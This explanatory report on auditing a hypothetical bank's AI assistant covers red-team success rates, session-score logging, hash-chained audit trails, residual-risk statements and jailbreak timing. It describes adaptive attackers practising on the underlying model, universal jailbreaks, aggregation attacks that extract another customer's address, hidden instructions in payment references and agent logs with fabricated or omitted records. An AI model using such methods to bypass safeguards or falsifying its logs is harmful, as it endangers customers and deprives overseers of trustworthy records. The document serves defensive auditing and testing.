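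Feng and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra show how far a measured success rate can fall below what a stronger attacker achieves. Eight existing attack methods each succeeded on between 0% and 6.3% of the 159 requests, while a new attacker that had practised against Astra itself succeeded on 38.4%. A tester who had used only the eight existing methods could have reported low rates with narrow margins of error.

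The attacker probably succeeded because it had practised on the model it was attacking. Against GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 53.5% of requests after training on that model, but on 7.5% after training only on a small Llama model. With the usual training settings, that practice would take roughly 34,000 conversations. The bank would surely notice that many on its own assistant, but an attacker could practise on the underlying model through the provider's interface, where the bank sees nothing. Feng and colleagues attacked the models without a deployer's instructions or guardrails, so the bank would still have to test whether what the attacker learned carries over to its assistant.

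The bank's claim should therefore name the attack types and the methods it is based on, including whether any attacker had practised on the model. When researchers publish a stronger method, the old bound still holds for the old attacks, but the bank needs a new test even if its assistant hasn't changed.

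## Session logs an auditor can check

The bank's test results apply to its customers only if the customers used the configuration that the testers attacked and the guardrail treated their sessions as the specification requires. The bank needs logs to prove both. With a good log, someone who wasn't involved can work out why the system allowed a turn, warned the customer, blocked a message or passed the conversation to staff.

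### Deciding what to log

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a company should start from the claim it wants to prove. An auditor can check a claim only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our session score stops suspicious conversations" specifies none of these. The bank could instead write that in November 2026, under version 4 of its session policy, the assistant ran no tool in any session after the score reached 1.

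To check that claim, an auditor needs the scoring service's log of session scores and the core banking system's log of look-ups, address changes and card orders. Under Zhao's rule, a single tool run after an alarm contradicts the claim. The records support the claim only if there is evidence that they cover every session. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

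This rule is stricter than ordinary audit practice because Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (whether an error is big enough to matter). The bank could allow for occasional deviations, as the PCAOB does. For example, it could claim that its tools stayed off after at least 99.9% of alarms, as long as it sets that figure before anyone reads the logs.

Zhao also excludes rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information, because an auditor can't tell from any log field whether a reply broke them. Logs are good evidence that a control ran as specified, but someone still has to read the conversation to decide whether it was harmful.

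### A sample record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, instructions and settings were in use during that conversation, and who had approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

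The hypothetical bank in this report avoids the problem by writing one record per turn. This is the record for the sixth turn of a session in which a customer tried to change an address:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | Record 418,207; 17 November 2026, 14:32:08 UTC |
| Session and turn | Session 7F3A, turn 6 |
| Customer | Pseudonym 91C2 |
| Configuration | C-41 |
| Text | Hashes of the message, retrieved material and reply; location of the transcript |
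| Turn score | 0.50, from scorer version 3.2 |
| Message filter | Passed; threshold 0.70 |
| Session score | 0.75 before, 1.05 after |
| Session rule | Allowance 0.20; identity check at 0.50; alarm at 1.00 |
| Tool call | Address change requested; not run |
| Action | Tools removed; conversation sent to staff |
| Human review | Case 1183, open |
| Integrity | Hash of record 418,206; hash of this record |

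A *hash* is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. The configuration number refers to a list of everything on the coverage matrix's configuration axis, such as the model version and guardrail settings, plus the session boundary. The record repeats the thresholds from that list. If the two copies differ, someone has changed a setting without registering a new configuration.

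The reviewer's decision comes later, so the bank adds it as a new record without changing the old one. The new record should include the reviewer's role, what they read, what they decided and when. It also has to include any reset of the session score, because the bank's rule lets named staff dismiss an alarm, and the next score would make no sense without a record of the reset.

### Replaying the score

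The bank's session score is a cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.2, so an auditor can replay the session with a pencil:

| Turn | Score before | Turn score | Calculation | Score after | Action in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 + 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 + 0.50 − 0.20 | 0.30 | Allowed |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 + 0.45 − 0.20 | 0.55 | Identity check, passed |
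| 4 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 + 0.20 − 0.20 | 0.55 | Allowed |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 + 0.40 − 0.20 | 0.75 | Allowed |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 + 0.50 − 0.20 | 1.05 | Tools removed, staff review |

The arithmetic is right, and no turn reached the message filter's threshold of 0.7. But the replay shows a gap in the specification, which calls for an identity check at 0.5. The score was still above 0.5 on turns 4 and 5, and the system did not require another check. The bank may have intended one check to be enough for a session, in which case it should state that in the specification.

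The entry for turn 3 is weak evidence if the assistant itself recorded that the customer had passed the check, because an attacker may have persuaded the assistant to accept only half of it. Zhao similarly distinguishes a confirmation in an agent's chat window from a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The bank's login system should therefore record the result, and for an address change it should also record the new address that the customer approved.

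Recording the score before and after each turn helps reveal missing records. If the record of turn 2 were missing, the score would jump from 0 after turn 1 to 0.30 before turn 3. Turn 4 didn't change the score from 0.55, so only the turn numbers would reveal that its record was missing. Neither check would detect a missing record of the last turn, so the bank also needs a closing record for each session with the total number of turns.

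This replay uses the recorded turn scores without checking them. To check them, the auditor needs the original text and the same version of the scorer. A pattern-matching scorer should give exactly the same score again, but a language model may not, as shown by the judges that changed their verdicts in Feng and colleagues' tests. The bank should therefore keep the scorer's original output and state how much variation it considers normal.

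### Test logs and the configuration they share

The log of test runs should contain much more than the production log, since its customers are fictional and there is little privacy risk in keeping everything. For each attempt, the bank should keep the full transcript, including any exchanges the attack software deleted. It should also record the attempt's cell in the coverage matrix, the attack method and its version, the turn and session scores, every judge's verdict, and why the attempt ended. The bank should still limit access to the log, because transcripts of successful attacks show how to repeat them.

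Test software often makes random choices, and a *seed* is the number that determines them. Mishra and colleagues fixed the seeds and model versions for their generated sessions and planned to publish a hash of the whole set, so that others could confirm they had the same data. A seed is less useful when testing a rented model, which may reply differently to identical messages. In that case, the transcript is the only reliable record of what happened.

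Logs need a separate category for attempts that ended because the test software crashed, since only attacks that the assistant resisted are evidence of resistance. The bank reported no successes in 260 attempts. If crashes had cut short 60 of them, only 200 would count, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate would rise from 1.1% to 1.5%. The bank can prevent inconvenient attempts from disappearing from the log by numbering each one before it starts.

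Both logs should use the same configuration numbers. Dates alone don't show which configuration a session used, because companies often release a new version to a few customers first. Suppose that in November, 92,000 sessions used configuration C-41 and 8,000 used C-42. If the testers attacked only C-41, their results do not cover the C-42 sessions. Under C-42, the customer in session 7F3A would have kept access to the assistant's tools, because the session's score of 1.05 would be below C-42's alarm threshold of 1.2.

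Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest a cryptographic check that the model a developer evaluated is the one it released. The bank has no access to a rented model's parameters, so it can't run this check and has to rely on the version name the provider returns with each reply. It should at least request a fixed version, since a general name such as "latest" can refer to different models in different months.

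The configuration list also makes it easier to decide what to retest. AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment when a company can show which parts of a system a change did not affect. An auditor could compare the lists for C-41 and C-42 to confirm that only the alarm threshold had changed.

### Altered records and missing records

In a *hash chain*, each record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone changes the turn score in record 418,207, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 418,208. Ojewale and colleagues built a small program that writes such a chain and another that replays it and reports the first mismatch.

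A hash chain protects the bank against careless editing more than against a determined insider. Someone who controls the log can change a record and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will pass the check. To expose such changes, the bank can send the latest hash to an outside party every day. If the auditor holds Monday's hash, nobody can rewrite Sunday's records without creating a mismatch, though someone could still alter Tuesday's records before that day's hash is sent.

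*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a local chain with regular entries on a blockchain. A bank doesn't need a blockchain, since any party outside its control can hold the hashes. The paper also mentions a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, for an agent log format with hash chaining and optional digital signatures. The bank could use a common format so that an auditor doesn't have to write new software for each client.

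An intact hash chain can still be missing records, because it protects only those that were written. In an experiment Zhao describes, researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. Zhao also proves that if an unlogged violation would leave every independent record unchanged, no sound rule can establish that the policy was always followed.

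The core banking system keeps its own log of every address change and card order, which the bank can compare with the assistant's log. Every change made through the assistant should match a turn record, and every tool call that the assistant's log marks as completed should match a change in the core system. An address change with no turn record would be a serious finding, but the auditor would first have to rule out that an employee had made it from the same system account.

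Disclosures are harder to check, because a reply that reveals someone's address changes nothing in the core system. The bank's web gateway could count the replies it delivers in each session, and the bank could compare that count with the turn records. A mismatch would show that a reply was missing but not what it contained. To make the text of replies checkable, the gateway would also have to store a hash of each one.

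Records can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two processes wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66% of the records were silently lost. With eight processes, the loss was 31.32%. The software also skipped damaged lines without reporting them unless somebody counted them separately. If the bank's 100,000 monthly sessions averaged eight turns, a loss of 9.66% would remove about 77,000 of its 800,000 turn records. These loss rates come from one logging design, so the bank should test its own under realistic load.

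Hash-chained logging adds too little time and storage to justify leaving turns out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. For the bank, one such record per turn would take up about 410 megabytes a month, excluding the transcripts.

### Sessions that raised no alarm

To save space or protect privacy, a company might log only the sessions that its guardrail flags. Suppose the bank's score catches 90 of the month's 100 hostile sessions and raises 200 false alarms. Staff could read the 290 logged conversations and calculate that 31% of the alarms were real, but the log would omit the ten attacks that the score missed. If the score had caught only 40 attacks, the log would be shorter but still wouldn't show the 60 it missed.

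Logging every session doesn't by itself reveal missed attacks. If ten were hidden among 99,710 unflagged sessions, staff would have to read about 26,000 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. The full log becomes valuable when the bank has new information or better tools. If a customer complains that a stranger knows their new address, or a tester discovers a new attack, the bank can search old sessions for the same pattern. It can also run an improved scorer over them to see which would now raise an alarm.

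Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company had already deleted the conversations it needed when an investigation began. They rate this a medium risk and suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example 90 days. That would preserve the context of attacks the guardrail detected, but not of those it missed. The bank should also keep a random sample of unflagged sessions for the longer period, along with any session in which the assistant used a sensitive tool or mentioned another customer.

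### Decision certificates

Mishra and colleagues propose a *decision certificate*, a structured explanation that the system can produce when a session score triggers an intervention. The certificate identifies the signals that contributed most and summarises the relevant parts of the conversation, without revealing thresholds or signal definitions that would help an attacker. The system generates it from the measured signals rather than from a language model's free-form account.

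Their sample certificate has a session score of 0.61, made up of 0.28 from drift, 0.22 from disclosure and 0.11 from falling refusals. It also contains the session identifier, the policy version, the level of response ("soft_warn"), a newly disclosed project name with its sensitivity, and a two-line summary for staff.

The contributions add up, but the drift contribution of 0.28 is hard to believe. With the default weights, it would mean that the embeddings of the customer's stated purpose and the later conversation had a cosine similarity of −0.6. They would point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for a conversation that moved from planning to operational detail. The refusal trend contributes 0.11, but a flat trend would already contribute 0.10, so only 0.01 reflects any decline. The figures are probably illustrative, but an auditor could use the same calculation to find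 a fault in a real certificate.

A certificate without a threshold suits a customer or a front-line employee, but an auditor can't use it to confirm that 0.61 should have triggered a warning. The bank should produce a fuller version for auditors and restrict access to it. Leaving out the threshold gives little protection if the bank uses the default of 0.45, which an attacker can look up.

Certificates also exist only for sessions that reached the threshold, so a file of certificates, like a log of flagged sessions, omits the sessions that stayed below it. Mishra and colleagues separately suggest recording the time, session, policy version, three signals and combined score on every turn. That record would be a better basis for an audit, and the bank could generate certificates from it when needed.

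### Actions and stated reasoning

In its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation report, AIUC argues against relying on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes in reasoning mode, to explain why the assistant did something. The report repeatedly recommends recording model reasoning, but an annex acknowledges that the displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps the model took.

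AIUC wants companies to keep *execution records* instead. These cover inputs and outputs, retrieved content, tool calls with their parameters and results, the identities and permissions used, guardrail decisions, human approvals and overrides, and each action's consequences. A company could still keep summaries of the model's reasoning, but should treat them as unverified explanations. AIUC adds that storing full reasoning can create privacy, security and legal risks.

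The argument is convincing when reasoning is used as proof, but less clearly so when it is used for investigation. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that it checked a customer's identity, the auditor still needs the login system's record of the check. But if the reasoning includes a "bank policy" that doesn't exist, staff could use it to find the turn where an attacker planted the policy, and confirm it in the transcript. The bank might keep reasoning for a short time for this purpose without using it as evidence that a control worked.

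A chat log is more likely to lack retrieved content than any other item on AIUC's list. If an attacker hid instructions in a payment reference, a log without that reference would show innocent-looking messages from the customer and no cause for the assistant's strange behaviour. Ojewale and colleagues warn that even a complete trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. The bank could test a suspected cause by replaying the session with fictional data, once with the payment reference and once without it.

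When a guardrail uses a language model to score a conversation, the evidence is the model's version, the input and the score. The model's short explanation for its score may help a reviewer, but it is not evidence.

### The draft logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, will be the international standard in this area. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached its final draft by early June 2026, and Zhao still listed it at that stage in October. A company that claims to comply should specify which draft it means.

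ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the earlier draft for comments and a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft requires logging functions to let users trace connections between events when doing so is technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. Entries should have timestamps and, where possible, appear in the order the events occurred. Events that may trigger an entry include a potential attack, a user's request, the outcome of that request and human oversight.

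Its documentation requirements would help the bank's auditor most. The bank would have to justify how it chooses which events to log, the precision of its timestamps and any limits it places on logging for privacy. It would also have to specify what happens when logging fails, for example when the log runs out of memory. An attacker could benefit from overloading the log if the assistant kept running without it.

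In the draft's general list, a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. A session number or session score would fit under the data, but the list doesn't mention either, so the bank could follow it and still be unable to replay a session.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a European draft that builds on the international one, is meant to support the AI Act's logging rules and has been open for formal comment since late May. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. It also defines an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. A scorer's failure to respond would count, so the bank should record "no score" instead of a zero.

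### Keeping less personal data

A log of 100,000 conversations a month would be a valuable target for attackers. EU data protection law also requires *data minimisation*, which limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The bank can reconcile this with an audit by storing turn records separately from transcripts. The turn records contain scores, versions, actions and hashes, but no text. The bank can then keep the transcripts for a shorter time and with stricter access.

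The hash chain should cover only the turn records. The bank can then delete a transcript without breaking the chain, because the turn record contains a hash of the text rather than the text itself. If a customer later produces a copy of the conversation, the bank can check whether its hash matches the one in the record. Even one different character would prevent a match, so the bank should define exactly how it stores text.

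Ordinary hashes don't hide short or predictable data. If customer numbers have eight digits, anyone can hash all 100 million possibilities and identify every customer in the log. The bank should calculate its pseudonyms and text hashes with a secret key that a different department holds. Even then, the turn records are personal data because the bank can link them to customers. They need their own retention period.

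Redaction can destroy the evidence of an attack. Suppose the assistant confirmed a customer's town, then their branch, then the date of their new card. If the bank replaces each detail with "removed", an auditor can't tell whether all three concerned the same person. Labels such as "customer B, town" and "customer B, branch" preserve the pattern without revealing the details. The scorer has to process the text before redaction, and an auditor who runs it on the redacted version may get a different score.

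Retention periods depend on how long harm can take to surface. The CEN draft requires a provider to keep logs of irreversible harm until someone can identify and attribute it. Disclosure of an address is irreversible, and the victim may not find out for months. The bank's assistant probably falls outside the high-risk rules that the draft supports, but the principle still makes sense. The bank might keep turn records for two years, ordinary transcripts for 90 days, and transcripts linked to an alarm, complaint or investigation until it closes the case.

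Auditors can often read transcripts without receiving copies. Gomez and colleagues describe a *clean room*, a controlled environment with no outside network access and no way to export data, in which the company logs everything the auditor does. They meant it to protect AI developers' secrets, but it would also suit customers' conversations. When one company can't share its logs with another, Ojewale and colleagues suggest sharing signed references to individual records, along with hashes and a few harmless fields such as the model version. The bank's provider could use this method to confirm which version served a session.

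Some companies have *zero-retention* contracts, under which the AI provider agrees not to store prompts or replies after processing them. Such a contract normally leaves the bank free to keep its own logs, but it removes a possible independent copy. The provider's bill may still include a count of calls, which the bank can compare with its turn records. If the bank also deletes its own transcripts immediately, the remaining evidence is much narrower:

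| What the bank keeps | What an auditor can check | What the auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Turn records and full transcripts | The score, the scorer's judgement and whether a conversation was harmful | Turns that nobody logged |
| Turn records and redacted transcripts | The score, the actions and most patterns of disclosure | The scorer's result on the original text |
| Turn records only | The score, thresholds, versions, order of turns and actions | Whether the turn scores were reasonable, or which attacks the score missed |
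| Flagged sessions only | Whether the alarms were justified | Missed attacks and the share of attacks detected |

A bank that keeps only turn records can recover some of the lost evidence by having staff review a random sample of conversations before deletion. Reviewers would record whether each conversation was harmful and whether its turn scores seemed reasonable. Two people would judge some of the same conversations so that the bank could measure how often they agreed. An auditor couldn't repeat those judgements once the conversations were deleted, but could watch the next review or read that month's sample before the bank deletes it.

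## Documenting the risk that remains

The bank has to expect that some attacks on its assistant will succeed. Someone must decide in advance whether that risk is acceptable. A *residual-risk statement* records the decision and the facts behind it, so that an auditor can check whether the person who accepted the risk understood it.

A vague entry might read: "Jailbreaks. Likelihood low, impact medium. Mitigated by guardrails and monitoring. Accepted." No test result could contradict it, because it doesn't name an attack, a success rate or a budget. It also has no owner and no end date, so it could stay in the register for years while the bank replaced the model, the tools and the guardrails.

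### Why two failure rates don't multiply

The hardest figure to get right is the number of attacks that succeed without raising an alarm. Suppose the bank gives its testers more time than in the earlier round, and 10% of their sessions now end with another customer's address. Suppose also that the session score misses 9.2% of attacks, the share that Corll's formula missed. If all of the month's 100 hostile sessions were attacks of this kind, multiplying the two rates would give

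100 × 0.10 × 0.092 = 0.92,

or about 11 undetected disclosures a year. That is right only if the two failures are independent, meaning that a successful attack is no more likely to escape detection than a failed one. If the sessions that escape detection are also sessions that succeed, the number is 9.2 a month, or about 110 a year. It could also be zero, if every successful attack raises an alarm. The two rates can't tell the bank which of these is true.

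These failures are unlikely to be independent. An early alarm removes the assistant's tools and stops most attacks, so successful attacks will come disproportionately from those the session score missed. The message filter and the session score also both rely on the turn scores, so a polite question that the turn scorer misjudges gets past both, and a conversation in Polish might too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes a similar problem, in which an attacker may talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't understand.

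OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, and says it does this to make the safeguards less likely to fail together. The bank could do something similar by buying its turn scorer from a different supplier than its model. This should make shared failures rarer, but the bank still wouldn't know how often they happen.

The bank therefore has to record both outcomes for the same sessions. Suppose its testers ran 500:

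| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Attack failed | 434 | 16 | 450 |
| Total | 454 | 46 | 500 |

Overall, 10% of attacks still succeed and the score still misses 9.2% of attacks, but in 30 of the 500 sessions the attack succeeded and the score missed it. That is 6% of sessions, or six undetected disclosures a month, and more than six times the 0.92% given by multiplying the two rates. The score missed 60% of the successful attacks and only 3.6% of the failed ones.

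Even this table doesn't show whether staff act on an alarm, and an alarm helps only if they do. If reviewers wrongly dismissed five of the 20 alarms on successful attacks, the number of unnoticed successes would rise from 30 to 35. The bank can measure how often this happens by putting test sessions into the ordinary review queue without telling reviewers which ones they are.

### An entry the bank can use

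With those results, the bank could write:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Aggregation: a logged-in customer pieces together another customer's address from small questions |
| Success rate | 50 of 500 sessions (10%; 95% upper bound 12.5%) |
| Success without an alarm | 30 of 500 sessions (6%) |
| Attempt budget | One session of up to 60 turns and four hours; adaptive attackers, both people and software |
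| System tested | Configuration C-41, in English, with all tools and guardrails on |
| Harm | A stranger learns where a customer lives, and the bank can't undo it |
| Other controls | Customers must log in, so the bank can identify the account and block it |
| Not tested | Polish; attacks over several sessions; attackers who had practised on the underlying model |
| Decision | Accepted with conditions by A. Nowak, head of retail banking, on 4 December 2026 |
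| Conditions | Fix finding F-12 by 15 January 2027; until then, staff review every session that mentions another customer |
| Expiry | 4 March 2027, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

A leaked address is a nuisance for most customers, but it could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner. Averaging these harms into a single rating of "medium" would conceal that, so the bank should describe the worst plausible case separately. It might also block the assistant from discussing any customer who has asked for extra protection.

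The list of other controls should include only those that limit this harm. The bank may notify customers whenever their address changes, which helps against card theft but does not limit disclosure. Blocking the attacker's account happens after the address has leaked, so at best it prevents a second disclosure.

The bank should be just as careful with its provider's controls. One of OpenAI's monitors for GPT-6 Astra looks for actions the user didn't authorise. OpenAI states that this monitor can't connect requests into a complete history if they are sent through one of its programming interfaces without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks these requests, but it can't pause the conversation automatically. A deployer that sends requests this way should record the gap in its own statement.

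The bank decides whether to accept the remaining risk. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board says that the institution, not the assessor or the tool's supplier, decides whether a deployment falls within its risk appetite. AIUC also wants a separate function to challenge the owner's assessment before that decision. The person who signs the acceptance should have the authority to switch the assistant off, because otherwise they can't really refuse the risk.

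### The safety case of Clymer and colleagues

A success rate for a four-hour budget doesn't show how many real attackers would spend four hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the success rate to real attackers' effort. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's safety case follows AISI's five-step process for evaluating safeguards. Its hypothetical developer has to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected damage from large-scale misuse above a set threshold. The attackers in this example are novices with less than $30,000.

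To measure the effort needed to evade the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to harm, and a red team tries to get them answered. Testers may split a request into parts and submit pieces of replies from any number of conversations, so the method can cover fragmentation. The developer grades each result from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards), then plots a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion.

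Constant account bans would disrupt the testing, so the developer measures their effect separately. Testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned. The developer then adds the time a second team needed to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

**Converting effort into risk.** The *uplift model* treats safeguards as a delay. Let p_pre(t) be an attacker's chance of success after t days with an unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) the chance with a protected one. If the attacker makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra days, then

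p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose an attacker making ten requests a day has a 30% chance of success after 20 requests, which takes two days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 12 days, the attacker needs 14 days to reach the same 30% chance, and many would give up before then. The model weights the chance of success at each duration by the share of attackers who would persist that long, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the number of attempts and the damage per success.

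The *uplift* is the resulting risk minus the risk if the assistant didn't exist. The printed formula for the risk without the assistant uses the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because the formula would otherwise mean that no protected assistant could ever add risk.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The red team keeps testing the assistant after release, with access to any jailbreaks that circulate online or on black markets, and its results update the estimate. If the forecast approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

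Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on many different harmful requests. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold.

The argument's top claim rests on three others: that the assistant adds significant risk only through the path the developer studied, that the evaluations and the response keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place. Each of these rests on further claims, such as that the red team is more skilled than a typical novice attacker. This layout would help an auditor dispute one claim and see which others depend on it. However, much of the evidence for the lowest-level claims is expert judgement.

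### What carries over to a bank

The bank can use the effort curves almost unchanged, measuring effort in hours instead of days. The curves are more informative than a single success rate because they show what an attacker gains from persisting. The bank can also test lockouts separately, continue testing after launch and set a deadline for its response.

Converting attack time into risk is much less reliable. Suppose testers need one hour to get an address with the guardrails off and six hours with them on. If half of all attackers would spend an hour but only 10% would spend six, the guardrails cut the share who succeed from 50% to 10%. If 30% would spend six hours, the share falls only to 30%. The remaining risk triples because of a number the bank has to guess, so the bank should report the result for several guesses.

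The assumption about time is the weakest for a bank. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, which gives the developer time to react, but someone could extract an address in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take few requests, and they leave fast harms as an open question. If a nearly infallible method became known and the bank took a month to respond, almost all of that month's 100 hostile sessions could succeed. The bank therefore needs a way to remove the customer look-up tool on the day such a method becomes known, and it should test that this works.

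Two other assumptions look doubtful. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but a working method on a public forum would surely attract people who hadn't thought of trying. The uplift model assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, but a customer collecting an address would switch to whichever questions the assistant answered most readily.

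Subtracting the risk that would exist anyway also makes less sense for a bank than for a model developer. The developer can reasonably argue that some information is available elsewhere. A caller might trick the bank's telephone staff into revealing the same address, but the bank is responsible for that risk too.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one approach among several. For the bank, the safety case is most useful as a list of claims to defend. The estimated number of harmed customers should carry little weight until the bank has data on how long attackers persist.

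### How long a bypass takes

In one comparison from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak against one leading model. Jailbreaking a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new method, roughly a fortyfold increase in time. AISI has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

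Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else. Other harmful requests were often much easier to get through. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on these findings, the speaker contrasts other kinds of harm with biological requests, for which one model took about five hours to break. AISI explains that companies may design extra monitors for a single category, so the bank can't assume that a customer's address gets the same protection.

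AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds in 2026, with fixes in between. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

The research organisation FAR.AI reached a more favourable result for the same family. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

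The two results for GPT-5.6 may differ largely because AISI's testers had access that real attackers lack. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. The bank should still give some of its testers similar access, because an employee could leak the details and a patient attacker could infer some of them. It should report those testers' results separately.

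A high cost for one bypass can also make a system seem safer than it is. A $14,000 method that works against 1,000 customers costs the attacker $14 per customer. Automation may reduce the cost further. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate in hours of human work should therefore state which tools the testers had.

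### Fixing a weakness and testing again

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a good example of a fix and a retest. The company's automated search found a universal jailbreak that let the model complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks when nothing blocked it. The rate was 10.0% with the safeguards on and fell to 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

OpenAI makes clear that the zero applies only to that attack. AISI expects more jailbreaks, which is a reason not to close a finding on such evidence alone. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks, tested systematic variations of them and searched for new methods. The old attacks and their variations produced no successful exploits on its benchmark, but the search found additional jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to fix.

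The bank could follow the same pattern. Suppose it responds to finding F-12, the 50 successful sessions, by adding an alarm that sounds when the assistant reveals a second detail about the same stranger. The remediation record might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-12, high severity; owner: head of digital channels; due 15 January 2027 |
| Change | Disclosure alarm added; configuration C-41 replaced by C-43 |
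| Old attacks | None of the 50 succeeded when rerun |
| New attacks | 9 of 300 succeeded (3%; 95% upper bound about 5%), with testers who knew about the change |
| Success without an alarm | 4 of 300 |
| Harmless customers | About 100 more false alarms in a month's silent run |
| Status | Risk reduced but still open; new acceptance required |

If the bank had rerun only the old attacks, it could have reported that the weakness was gone. The new attacks show that the weakness is smaller but still there. The last test also matters because 100 extra false alarms give reviewers more work, and they may then dismiss real attacks more often.

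The bank may postpone some fixes. AIUC's list of evidence includes exceptions with expiry dates, and the bank should give each postponed fix its own date and reason. An auditor should look for exceptions that the bank has renewed several times, since these are effectively permanent.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

An acceptance applies to the system that the bank tested and the threats it knew about. AIUC proposes a long list of changes that should prompt a reassessment, including changes to models, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and the threat environment. For the bank's assistant, the main ones are:

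| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider retires the current version | All attack types, with guardrails on and off |
| Prompt | New instructions tell the assistant to be more forthcoming | Conditioning, aggregation and harmless conversations |
| Guardrail | Staff raise the alarm threshold from 1.0 to 1.2 | Detection, false alarms and undetected successes |
| Tools | The assistant can now make payments | Every attack that could misuse the new tool, and a new description of the harm |
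| Memory | The assistant remembers earlier sessions | Poisoned context and conditioning across sessions |
| Threat | Researchers publish a stronger attack method | The affected attack types, using the new method |

The bank should map each change to the entries it affects. If a change goes beyond what the bank approved, AIUC wants the bank to revisit the decision before expanding use. The payment tool would clearly require this, because the old entry describes a leaked address, and whoever signed it did not accept the risk that customers' money could be stolen.

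A model change can be risky even when the new model comes from the same family. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Luna as its fastest and most cost-efficient model, so a bank might well switch to it to save money. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% and Luna refused 73.8%. On cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5% and Luna 87.5%. A more capable model doesn't necessarily resist attacks better, either. AISI found almost no correlation between general ability and robustness, and ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

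Threats can change while the bank's system stays the same. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond.

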